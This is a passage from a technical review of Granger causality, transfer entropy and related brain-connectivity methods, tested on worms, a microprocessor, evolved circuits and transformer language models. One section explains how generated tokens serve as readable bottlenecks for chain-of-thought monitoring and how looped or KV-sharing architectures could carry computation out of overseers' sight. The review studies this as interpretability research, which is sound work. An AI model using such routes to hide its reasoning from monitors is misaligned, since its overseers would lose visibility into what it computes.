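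Comparing only consecutive snapshots can give a wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose a neuron's activity equals 0.3 times its last value plus 0.4 times the value before that, plus noise. An analyst who compares only consecutive values will estimate the one-step effect as 0.5 instead of 0.3, because the last value is correlated with the one before it. Kinger and colleagues also avoid this error, by including all the snapshots between the cause and the effect.

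They report that their inferred connections match the worm's known wiring better than those of existing methods. This is encouraging, but the findings of Randi and colleagues suggest that matching the wiring is weak evidence of having found how the neurons influence each other. Agreement with measured responses to stimulation would be more convincing. The recordings are also incomplete and slow. Only 231 of the worm's 302 neurons can be identified reliably, and Kinger and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded neurons bias the estimates. The recordings captured four snapshots a second, while a signal crosses a synapse in tens of milliseconds.

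### A computer chip running video games

Engineers know what each part of a computer chip does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, as if it were a brain. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a program could simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, with no one playing, and analysed its activity with several standard neuroscience methods.

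For Granger causality, they recorded from five regions of the chip:

- two parts of the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals
- the registers, which hold numbers temporarily
- the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic
- the status bits, which record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero

Each recording was a smoothed average of how often the transistors around a point were switching, in imitation of an electrode that picks up many neurons at once. Jonas and Kording then calculated conditional Granger causality, using 20 past time steps and 100 stretches of activity from each game. The results were mixed:

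| Connection | What the analysis found | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Influence | The decoder does affect the status bits |
| Registers to accumulator | Influence | The registers do affect the accumulator |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Influence in *Donkey Kong* | The two parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | No influence in *Pitfall* | The accumulator does affect the registers |

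The analysis also indicated that the decoder influenced the registers, which is plausible because the decoder's signals control them. Jonas and Kording did not score all 20 possible connections among the five regions, so their results do not provide a hit rate or precision. They concluded that the method gave some high-level insight but revealed little about how the processor works.

The chip's clock, a regular signal that keeps all the parts in step, may have caused the false connection. It is an input to every region but was not one of the five recordings. Averaging over many transistors could also have mixed signals from neighbouring circuits.

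The missed connection is harder to judge. The accumulator can send its contents to the other registers, but *Pitfall* may have made little use of this during those ten seconds. If so, Granger causality described the recording correctly, even though it missed a connection in the chip's design. Jonas and Kording could have tested this by changing the accumulator's contents during the simulation and checking whether the other registers changed.

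In another part of the study, they did intervene, forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Doing this to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while for 186 others it stopped only one game. Those 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two binary digits, that only one of the games happened to need at that point, so calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The intervention correctly showed that a game depended on a transistor, but it did not show what the transistor was for.

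A processor may be too unlike a brain to be a fair test of neuroscience's methods. Jonas and Kording agree that results from a chip may not carry over to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has fewer modules, only one type of transistor and no randomness. Their argument is convincing for the number of modules but less so for the lack of randomness, which made transfer entropy fail for the two units that copied each other.

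### Circuits that evolved to see motion and locate sounds

The chip study has only a handful of connections to judge by. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted hits and errors in 169 small circuits whose workings they could calculate exactly. They had found that transfer entropy gives wrong values for some logic gates, and they wanted to know how often such gates occur in circuits that perform a useful task.

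The circuits evolved instead of being designed. Each circuit had on-off neurons connected by two-input logic gates. A circuit that did better at its task was more likely to pass on its design, with random changes, to the next generation. One task was to use two light sensors to tell whether an object was moving in one direction, moving in the other or standing still. The other was to tell which of five directions a sound came from, using the difference between its arrival times at two ears. For each task, 100 populations evolved for 10,000 generations. Perfect circuits emerged in 98 populations for motion detection and in 71 for sound location.

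Tehrani-Saleh and Adami first calculated how much information pairwise transfer entropy could account for in theory. They disabled each gate in turn to find the ones that affected performance, and found an average of 5.23 such gates per motion detector and 7.13 per sound locator. They then added up transfer entropy's known error for each of these gates, based on the gate's type. In an average motion detector, transfer entropy would correctly measure 3.31 bits and miss 1.33 bits (about 29% of the total). In an average sound locator, it would correctly measure 3.95 bits and miss 2.39 bits (about 38%).

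In a second test, the researchers recorded every neuron while each circuit ran through every possible trial of its task. They calculated transfer entropy for every pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a connection. For the ground truth, they traced the gates joining each pair and used a table of all the circuit's possible states to exclude inputs that made no difference to the neuron receiving them.

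| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections reported | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Absent connections reported as real | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Hit rate | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Precision | 46% | 38% |

The last row follows from the first two. For motion detection, 13.1 of the 28.3 connections the method reported were real (46%). For sound localisation, 21.5 of 55.9 were real (38%). More than half of the reported connections were therefore false in both tasks.

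As in the earlier example of 512 neurons, a low false-alarm rate still produces many false reports because most possible connections do not exist. The published rates imply that a typical motion detector had about 19 real connections and 237 absent ones. A 70% detection rate would then give about 13 correct reports, and a 6.4% false-alarm rate would give about 15 false ones.

The map was still much better than guessing. A randomly chosen pair of neurons would be connected about 7% of the time in the motion detectors and 10% of the time in the sound locators. A connection reported by transfer entropy was roughly six times as likely to be real in the motion detectors and four times as likely in the sound locators.

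Some of the false connections ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute these to repeating patterns in the activity, which can make one neuron's past match another's future by accident. More recording would probably not have removed the errors, because the data already covered every possible trial. Other conditions were also favourable, since the neurons had no noise, the recording included all of them, and the experimenters knew that each neuron's state depended only on the previous time step.

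The main limitation is that only pairwise transfer entropy was tested. Conditioning on the other neurons would probably have removed many of the false connections and revealed the XOR gates, though it could also have hidden the influence of neurons that duplicate one another.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's analysis also used the most lenient threshold, counting every transfer entropy value above zero as a connection. A higher threshold would probably have raised precision, as it did in Barjuan and colleagues' simulated neuronal culture. But no threshold could have improved the hit rate, short of reporting every pair as connected, because transfer entropy was exactly zero for the connections the analysis missed.

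The error rates also differed between the two tasks, even though the circuits were made of the same kinds of parts and the analysis was identical. The false-alarm rate was 6.4% for motion detectors and more than twice that for sound locators, so the rate measured on motion detectors would have been a poor estimate for sound locators.

### Artificial networks as a testing ground

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists should routinely test their methods on artificial networks. Experimenters can record and alter every unit of such a network, which is impossible even in *C. elegans*. She prefers artificial networks to a microprocessor as a test system because they have more in common with brains. Like neurons, their units add up weighted inputs from many others and work in parallel, and some trained networks predict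 the activity of real neurons well.

Unlike a microprocessor, a trained network does not come with an explanation of how it works. Lindsay considers this an advantage. A researcher who already knows the answer may be guided by that knowledge and wrongly credit the method with finding it. She proposes using the method to form a hypothesis, then testing the hypothesis with an experiment on the network. She grades the outcome on four levels:

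- The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
- They offer some intuition but nothing to act on.
- They suggest a specific experiment.
- They suggest an experiment, and it confirms them.

Lindsay gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. Suppose a method appears to separate the patterns of activity that represent the digit from those that represent the noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. She also suggests that researchers choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, so that failures are reported too.

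If applied to connections, this procedure would measure precision well, because an experimenter could test each reported connection by changing its source. To measure the hit rate, the experimenter would also have to test some of the pairs that the method had not reported, which is easy to do in an artificial network by taking a random sample.

Such tests have already cast doubt on neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus must be important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which this selectivity mattered much less to performance than expected from the neuroscience literature, and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

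Critics may object that artificial networks are too different from brains for the results to carry over. Training adjusts all the connections to reduce a measured error, whereas brains develop through evolution and local changes at synapses. Most artificial networks have no internal noise, and a single unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not. Lindsay replies that a network only has to satisfy the assumptions of the method under test. Scientists use the same methods on different species without expecting their brains to work the same way. If a method fails on a network that satisfies all its stated assumptions, the method's defenders should say which unstated assumption the network violates. They can then add the missing feature, such as noise, to the network and repeat the test.

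This reply is reasonable, but a method that works on an artificial network may still fail on a brain. People who oversee AI systems want to understand the artificial network itself, so its difference from brains is less of a problem for them. Lindsay's condition about assumptions matters more. She points out that a network whose signals travel only forward has no activity that unfolds over time unless someone adds it, and Granger causality needs past activity to make predictions.

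Another response to the objection is to make the test system more like an animal. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that sees moving stripes and swims to follow them. Its neural circuit is based on studies of real fish. The researchers had a language model write and improve programs to forecast the activity of 36 units in the circuit, and the best program made far smaller errors than standard forecasting methods.

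That program had nevertheless learned the wrong influences. The simulated circuit has two visual stages, and the second depends on signals from the first. The program largely missed this dependence and instead learned influences between units in the second stage, which are not connected to one another. Its forecasts became much worse when the fish saw a pattern of motion that was not in the training data.

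Lueckmann and colleagues also showed that choosing a model by its forecast accuracy can favour a false model over the true one. They took the equations that had generated the circuit's activity but removed the input from the eyes, as if an experimenter had failed to record it. The equations then forecast the activity less accurately than a simple average of its recent values.

The results improved when the researchers told the language model which units were connected, but not how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this second search recovered the correct signs and approximate strengths, and its error in estimating the influences was less than a thirtieth of the first program's. It also performed much better on the unfamiliar motion.

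The same approach is being tested on real brains. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026), researchers fitted models to recordings of cortical activity, simulated switching off one area at a time, and compared the results with experiments that used light to silence the real areas. Lueckmann and colleagues report that models with biological constraints matched the experiments better than generic networks did.

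The zebrafish's wiring helped by ruling out connections, including all those within the second visual stage. A transformer's wiring is fully known, but it allows nearly every forward influence, so an analyst would still have to find out which of them the model uses on a given input.

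## Which assumptions hold inside a transformer

Granger causality and transfer entropy both depend on a signal's past. Brain recordings are already ordered in time, but in a transformer the analyst has to choose what to treat as time. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, so layer or text position could serve as time, but neither completely fits the methods' definition of the past.

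### Layers as time

*C03 — Transfer Entropy*, an entry in Mechanistic Validity's online catalogue of methods for checking claims about a model's inner workings, treats layers as time steps. Its formula measures how much an early component's output reduces uncertainty about a later component, beyond what the later component's own state one layer earlier provides.

Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, but an attention head has no state in the previous layer to serve as that past. Each head belongs to a single layer and runs once per token. Head 7 in layer 9 and head 7 in layer 10 share an index but have separate weights. Without the term for the target's past, transfer entropy reduces to ordinary mutual information, which cannot distinguish influence from common input.

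The residual stream does persist from layer to layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats each number in the stream as a unit and follows all 4,096 through 64 recording points in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Most units correlate strongly from one layer to the next, as one would expect of a running sum, so a unit's "own past" has a clear meaning. But 64 steps is a very short series, and its statistics change with depth, which violates the assumption of stationarity. An analyst would need to fit a separate forecast for each step across many texts. A linear forecast for 4,096 units has about 17 million weights per step, and it would only approximate a computation whose exact equations the analyst already has.

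### Tokens as time

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) describes a transformer as a nonlinear autoregression and next-token prediction as a kind of Granger inference. This is a fair description of how a model handles text, since the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. It is less useful for tracing influence between components. A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 10 both run before the model moves on to the next token, so the first influences the second with a lag of zero.

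Suppose head A writes an independent random bit at every token, and head C, in a higher layer, copies that bit at the same token. A's previous bit gives no information about C's current one, so the transfer entropy from A to C is 0 even though C only copies A. Faster sampling can sometimes separate such events in a brain, but a transformer has no time steps between consecutive tokens. The analyst can avoid the problem by also using the same token's activity in lower layers to predict C's output, because influence within a token only runs from lower layers to higher ones.

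Tokens influence later tokens at a lag that varies by position. An attention head may copy from the previous word at one position and from a note 300 tokens back at the next. An analysis that includes only the past 20 tokens will miss the note.

Treating token positions as time steps can also make later layers appear to influence earlier ones. Suppose each document is about either law or medicine, with equal odds. A head in layer 20 uses enough of the preceding text to indicate the topic correctly every time. A head in layer 5 responds only to the current word, which points to the right topic 80% of the time. The layer-5 head's value at the previous token leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty about its next value. Adding the layer-20 head's value at the previous token reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the transfer entropy from layer 20 to layer 5 is 0.18 bits. In the other direction it is 0. A connectivity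 map would therefore show a one-way influence from the later layer to the earlier one, even if the model was only processing a fixed text, where no such influence is possible.

Conditioning on the target's own past also loses its original purpose, because a head carries nothing forward to its own next run. A neuron can carry its state forward, so analysts condition on that state to avoid crediting its effects to another neuron. A head's past may still predict its present because text is repetitive, and conditioning on that past can then hide a real influence, as happened with Ay and Polani's two alternating units.

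Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, made a third choice for networks simpler than transformers. They converted each neuron's activity to 0 or 1, treated each training example as one time step, and calculated transfer entropy between neighbouring layers. The values fell during training. They are hard to interpret as information passing between layers, because a layer's response to one example affects the next layer's response to the *same* example, again with zero lag. It can affect the response to the following example only through the small change training makes to the weights between examples. One experiment also used a window of only 20 examples, and chance patterns in such a short series can produce positive values.

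### From late layers back to early ones

In an ordinary transformer, the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. So once the analyst conditions on the text so far, late-layer activity at earlier tokens provides no further information about early-layer activity at the current token. Information from late layers can reach early layers only through generated tokens, where an overseer can look for it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore treats generated tokens as "interpretable bottlenecks".

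Some newer designs can avoid this bottleneck. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text. For a model that reasons in writing, the chain for a whole response is at most as long as the chain for a single pass through the network. In Meta's COCONUT, which feeds internal vectors back into the model in place of tokens, the chain grows with every reasoning step. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes feeding the layer outputs at one position, including the final state, into the next position. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) argues that some looped models could also pass information from late computation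 on one token to early computation on a later token, if the loops share their stored keys and values.

An outsider may not know whether the model they are studying is looped. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would be compatible with some looping.

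Looped models suit the forecasting methods better in one respect, because the same head runs several times per token and so has an earlier state to condition on. An arrow from a late layer to an early one could be real in these models, although it is always spurious when an ordinary model reads a fixed text.

### Conditioning on the whole stream

The standard advice for studying a brain is to condition on every other direct cause of the target, but researchers usually haven't recorded them all. An analyst can record and condition on everything in a transformer, but this removes the real links along with the false ones.

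Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, explain why. Take the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position in the text. The next layer computes its queries, keys, values and feed-forward updates from that stream and from fixed weights, and from nothing else. The same is true of the layer after it, and so on up to the output. If E is any earlier component, L any later one and S the whole stream at a layer between them, then

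I(L; E | S) = 0

The transfer entropy from E to L is therefore zero once the analyst conditions on S. The same is true for every earlier component, including those whose output L uses, because their influence reaches L through S, so the result shows only that any influence passed through S.

Qasim and colleagues checked the property on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They replaced the stream at each layer with the stream from a different task, and the output probabilities then matched the other task's exactly. This result was almost certain because the swap replaced everything the later layers read, but it confirms that the software follows the equations. In layers where attention covers only a sliding window, the keys also depend on a token's place in the window. The analyst knows that place in advance, so it adds no uncertainty.

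Conditioning on the other components' outputs instead of the stream does not solve the problem. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* proposes this, with a conditioning set that includes every other component that could influence the target. Suppose X is a head in layer 5 and Y is a head in layer 9 that copies X's output. The conditioning set contains the token vectors and the outputs of layers 1 to 4, which add up to the stream that X read. If the set covers all positions, it determines X's output, so X adds no information about Y and scores 0.

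The catalogue suggests that zero transfer entropy and high mutual information mean two components share a common cause. In a deterministic network, direct copying produces the same scores. Mechanistic Validity recommends using these scores to pick candidate links and then testing them by intervention. The tests would expose false links, but a real link that scored 0 would never become a candidate.

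Statisticians call the broken assumption *faithfulness*. It says that if two variables are independent given some others, no direct link joins them. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations and influences that cancel out among its violations. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which X drives Y, Y drives Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so a standard algorithm deletes the real link from Y to Z. The algorithm also correctly rejects a direct link from X to Z, which leaves Z with no cause.

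Analyses of real models rarely give exact zeros, because nobody conditions on every number at every position. Researchers condition on a selection or summary instead, so the size of the result depends partly on what they left out.

Some recent models do not keep everything in a single stream. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes *Attention Residuals*, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that keeps a separate sum for each group of four transformer layers. In these models, one layer's input no longer contains everything that later layers will read. Transfer entropy can therefore be positive when the analyst conditions on that input alone, but it falls to zero again when the analyst also conditions on the stored sums.

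### One bit and two copies

Suppose the tester's note is equally likely to recommend option 2 or option 3. Two heads, A and A′, read the note, and each writes the recommended option into its own part of the stream. A later head, C, copies what A wrote and doesn't read what A′ wrote.

| Measurement | For A | For A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared with C | I(C;A) = 1 bit | I(C;A′) = 1 bit |
| The same, given the other copy | I(C;A given A′) = 0 bits | I(C;A′ given A) = 0 bits |
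| Effect on C of ablating the head | C loses the bit | None |

The pairwise measure gives full credit to both heads, while the conditional measure gives no credit to either. More prompts would not help, because A and A′ never differ. Ablation, which removes one head's output, distinguishes them immediately.

Exact copies are an extreme case. If A′ misreads the note on 1% of prompts, the information C shares with A given A′ rises to 0.08 bits, while the information C shares with A′ given A stays at 0. The conditional measure now correctly identifies A as the source. But A supplies C's entire bit, and a value of 0.08 bits makes its contribution look negligible. The estimate also depends on only about ten prompts in every thousand. A researcher who dropped weak links to control false alarms would probably drop this one.

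### Why the amount of information can be meaningless

A transformer's activity is a fixed function of its input, apart from rounding and the random choice of each generated token. Probabilities still make sense because the analyst can vary the text, but amounts of information are more problematic.

If a network's input varies continuously and a layer's activity is an exact, smooth function of it, their mutual information is infinite, because one reveals the other to unlimited precision. If the input comes from a finite list, the mutual information can't exceed the list's entropy, and it usually equals that entropy whatever the network has learned. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, found that the measure is unusable as a training target because it is either infinite or constant over wide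 ranges of weights.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the second result for transformers. With smooth activation functions and ordinary random starting weights, two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. They wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at all positions in one layer.

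The final state therefore contains the tester's note in full, so the mutual information between the two equals the note's entropy, even in a model that always ignores the note when it answers. Nikolaou and colleagues say that rounding activity to fewer digits could create exceptions, but usually no information disappears completely.

Analysts get more informative figures by ignoring small differences in activity, most simply by sorting it into bins. Suppose four equally likely prompts give a neuron the values 0.12, 0.18, 0.61 and 0.93. Bins 0.5 wide separate these into two pairs, so the neuron appears to hold 1 bit about the prompt. The estimate rises to 1.5 bits with bins 0.25 wide and to 2 bits with bins 0.05 wide.

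This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network first takes in information about its inputs and then goes through a long compression phase, in which its layers discard much of that information. They linked this compression to the network's ability to handle new examples. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2019) argued that none of this holds in general and that the findings reflected the assumptions made to get a finite estimate.

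Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined the original network, which had 4,096 possible inputs. As the bins shrank, the estimates at every stage of training approached 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs, and the compression disappeared.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead reported compression, using estimators that adjust to the network's activity. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed that results could support or contradict the information bottleneck theory depending on how the activity was binned.

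Goldfeld and colleagues suggested that the earlier experiments had been measuring clustering. During training, inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activity, so more of them fall into the same bin. This clustering is real and may be worth studying, but it changes the geometry of the activity without removing information about the inputs.

They also put noise into the network itself, so that later layers actually couldn't detect small differences between inputs. This made the mutual information finite and well defined. Moderate noise did little harm. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors with no noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 at a level of 0.5. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) reports a related approach, in which a vision transformer is trained with a penalty on the information in each head's update.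 Under the heaviest penalty, only one head remained active. Both approaches make the information measurable by training a different network, so they don't measure it in a model that is already deployed.

Noise or binning that exists only in the analysis can also make information appear to increase from one layer to the next. In a chain of layers, a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one, but *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that binned estimates need not obey this rule. Suppose one layer gives two prompts the values 0.12 and 0.18, and the next multiplies them by ten. With bins 0.5 wide, the first layer appears not to distinguish the prompts, while the second does. An analyst might conclude that the information distinguishing them entered at the second layer.

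Granger causality has a similar problem. If adding the source makes the forecast of the target exact, the error variance with the source included is 0 and the ratio is infinite. If the conditioning set already makes the forecast exact, both variances are 0 and the ratio is undefined. Software will usually still produce a number, because of rounding or because the linear model fits imperfectly, but that number measures the misfit as much as the influence.

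### What a head's length leaves out

An electrode records one voltage at a time, and time-series software expects one number per unit at each time step. An attention head outputs a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so several studies reduce it to its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) records the length of each head's output over 100 generated tokens and looks for synergy and redundancy between heads. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this analysis as time-lagged, so it treats the lengths as a time series with tokens as the time steps.

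Suppose a head writes (3, 4) when the note recommends option 2 and (4, 3) when it recommends option 3. Both vectors have length 5, so length doesn't distinguish the two cases. A later head can recover that one bit of information by subtracting one coordinate from the other, but any measure based on length would score the connection zero. Length can also change in ways that no later component responds to, such as a larger update in a direction that nothing reads.

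In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that length "conflates magnitude with direction". They use it because it resembles the signal from a brain scan, which shows how active a region is but not what it represents. Length can show which heads are active on the same tokens, which may be enough to group them, but it is poor evidence that one head passed particular content to another.

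A summary this coarse also makes common input harder to remove. All the heads in a layer read the same stream, and Li and colleagues consider this shared input the main source of misleading correlations. Their correction removes the part of each head's activity that a linear fit can predict from the length of the stream. If two heads respond to a word that changes the stream's direction but not its length, the correction doesn't remove the resulting correlation.

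Keeping the whole vector would be better in principle. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), faithfulness can hold between whole vectors even when exact or XOR-type relations among the numbers inside them violate it. But whole vectors require more data. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B works in 128 dimensions, and Goldfeld and colleagues note that the number of samples a good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even with noise in the network.

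### Which of neuroscience's problems remain

| Problem | In a transformer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-flow delay | Gone | Software reads the activity itself |
| Slow sampling | Gone | Every step of the computation is available |
| Measurement noise | Gone | The recorded numbers are the ones the model used |
| Unrecorded units | Gone if the analyst records everything | Anyone with the weights can record every component |
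| Common input | Still present | All heads in a layer read the same stream |
| Redundancy | Still present | Several heads can carry the same content |
| Synergy | Still present | An attention weight depends on a query and a key together |
| Changing statistics | Still present | Each layer has its own weights, and the text keeps changing |
| Zero lag | New | Components at one token act on each other with no tokens in between |
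| Determinism | New | Exact dependence hides real links and makes information infinite or constant |
| Choice of unit | New in this form | A head writes a vector, with no obvious single number to stand for it |

Most of the problems that disappear in a transformer are ones that better instruments would solve, since its activations can be recorded perfectly. The remaining problems concern the relation between prediction and influence, which perfect recording doesn't change. Zero lag and the choice of unit have parallels in neuroscience, where signals can be faster than the scanner and region boundaries can be badly drawn, but a better scanner could at least reduce those problems.

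An analyst can also reintroduce the problem of unrecorded common inputs by leaving out parts of the model. Li and colleagues omit the feed-forward blocks from their map, so a block that drives two attention heads becomes such an input.

### What dynamic causal modelling could add

A transformer's equations are already in its code, but they are too large to serve as an explanation. Dynamic causal modeling (DCM) isn't needed to discover them, but its method of comparing models might help to choose between simpler explanations. One hypothesis might be that the note reaches the answer directly, through a few late heads. Another might be that earlier heads first copy it to the end of the question, and the answer position reads it from there. Each hypothesis is a small diagram with perhaps three groups of components. The analyst could change the note or disturb one group at a time, fit both diagrams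 to the results and compare their model evidence. The analyst's changes would roughly correspond to the driving inputs in the original DCM equation. The terms that let an input alter a coupling could represent attention, which routes information differently for different texts.

Researchers would have to replace DCM's equation, because it assumes continuous time and couplings that stay fixed unless an experimental input changes them. In a transformer, each layer applies its own weights once. Replacing the equation would leave mainly Bayesian model comparison, which researchers can use without DCM.

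The probabilities would also need careful interpretation. DCM treats whatever a diagram fails to explain as noise, but a transformer's internal computation has almost no noise, so the unexplained part is error from simplifying the transformer. Suppose one diagram's log evidence exceeds the other's by an average of 0.003 per prompt. After 1,000 prompts the lead is 3, which gives that diagram a probability of 95%. After 10,000 prompts the lead is 30 and the probability is nearly 100%, although both diagrams may explain very little of what the transformer does. It would be fairer to test whether the winning diagram predicts the effects of interventions that the analyst did not use to fit it.

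Blocking one route would be quicker if there were only two to choose between. The comparison would be more useful where many routes each contribute partially and an overseer wants a short account of their relative strengths. No one appears to have published a dynamic causal model of a transformer. Li and colleagues mention the idea only as a possible extension of their correlation maps.

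## Statistical studies of activity inside language models

Researchers have applied several other brain methods to working language models. Their results show that activity inside a trained model is highly organised, but it is much less clear whether any of these methods traced information from one component to another.

### Transfer entropy and its nearest relatives

The most direct attempt is Barham's doctoral dissertation, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (2025), which proposes using transfer entropy to map information flows between a transformer's components. It also aims to answer criticisms of the measure and validate it for this purpose. The published abstract does not specify which components Barham compared, what served as time, how Barham estimated the values or what the maps showed. The choice of time axis matters because an attention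 head has no past of its own if layers serve as time, and influence within a single token has zero lag if tokens do. The abstract alone therefore provides no evidence for or against the accuracy of transfer entropy in a transformer.

No one appears to have published a standard Granger analysis of a language model's components. Bai relates Granger causality to the sequence of tokens, not to the components that process them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It tests whether the activity of some heads predicts that of another, but it uses activity from the same token and leaves out the target head's own past activity.

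The researchers ran 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through several models. They fitted linear regressions to predict each head's key vectors from those of other heads in the same layer or earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five best predictor heads together explained an average of 76% of the variance in a head's keys. When the same model had random weights, one head explained less than 5% of the variance in another's keys.

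The best predictors were mostly in the target's own layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot influence one another at that token. They predict one another because they read the same residual stream in overlapping directions. An analyst used to Granger causality might mistake this for a lot of communication between heads. For example, suppose the stream contains two numbers, p and q, and one head's key is (p, q) while another's is (p + q, p − q). Either key determines the other exactly, although neither head received anything from the other.

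The weights of OLMo-2, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, support this explanation. The key weights of heads in the same layer overlapped more and more as training went on. The researchers also used the prediction to halve the memory needed for the key-value cache, by storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest. This lowered accuracy by an average of 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

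*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) treats the activity in one layer as a mixture of hidden concepts, each of which can depend on concepts at earlier tokens and on other concepts at the same token. Ordinary Granger causality leaves out this same-token, or zero-lag, dependence. But because the method uses a single layer, the arrows between tokens in its graph are not routes through the network. Attention in a layer reads the earlier positions' inputs to that layer, not their outputs, so on a fixed text, the layer's output at one token cannot affect its output at the next. An arrow between the two must reflect something they both inherited from lower layers or from the text. The graph may still describe how concepts follow one another in a passage.

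*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) also learns a directed graph of concepts, in GPT-2 Medium, and tests it by intervention. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a small number of active features. Interventions guided by the graph scored 5.65 on a measure of how strongly they affected later activity, compared with 2.48 for interventions guided by a ranking of the features without a graph and 1.03 for random interventions. The graph was therefore good at finding influential features. But because the score measures the size of the effects, a graph with many wrong arrows could still do well if it identified the right features. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly links features in neighbouring layers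 by correlation and then checks the resulting groups by ablation.

### A correlation map of attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues made two maps of each model's attention heads, one of the wiring and one of the activity. For the wiring map, they took every pair of heads in different layers, multiplied the earlier head's output weights by the later head's query, key and value weights, and added the sizes of the three products. The sum measures how much of the earlier head's output the later head can pick up.

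The activity map shows correlations between the lengths of the heads' outputs over a large sample of ordinary text. The correlation between two heads is the same in both directions, so the map doesn't show the direction of any influence between them. An analyst could add directions by noting which head comes first, but layer order shows only which way an influence could run, not whether there was one.

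The wiring and activity maps had little in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between wiring strength and activity was 0.075, so one accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the other. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, two small models of nearly the same design, the correlation was about zero overall, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. Randi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between wiring and influence in the worm. The mismatch is less surprising in a transformer, whose wiring allows nearly every part to influence the parts after it.

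Li and colleagues also tested whether the activity map could recover a known feature of Llama's design, which is that its heads come in groups of four that share key and value weights. The map did detect this grouping. Among heads in the same layer, correlations averaged 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between them. However, heads in the same layer cannot pass anything to each other, so these strong correlations came from a shared source. Li and colleagues' correction for the stream's length did not remove them, and heads in the same layer were also strongly correlated in GPT-2 Small and Pythia.

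Li and colleagues' most important test used a circuit in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had identified by altering the model's activity. The circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". Its 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, have seven different roles. They recorded the model's activity on 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, used an algorithm to sort all 144 heads into groups whose activity rose and fell together, and then checked whether heads with the same role were in the same group.

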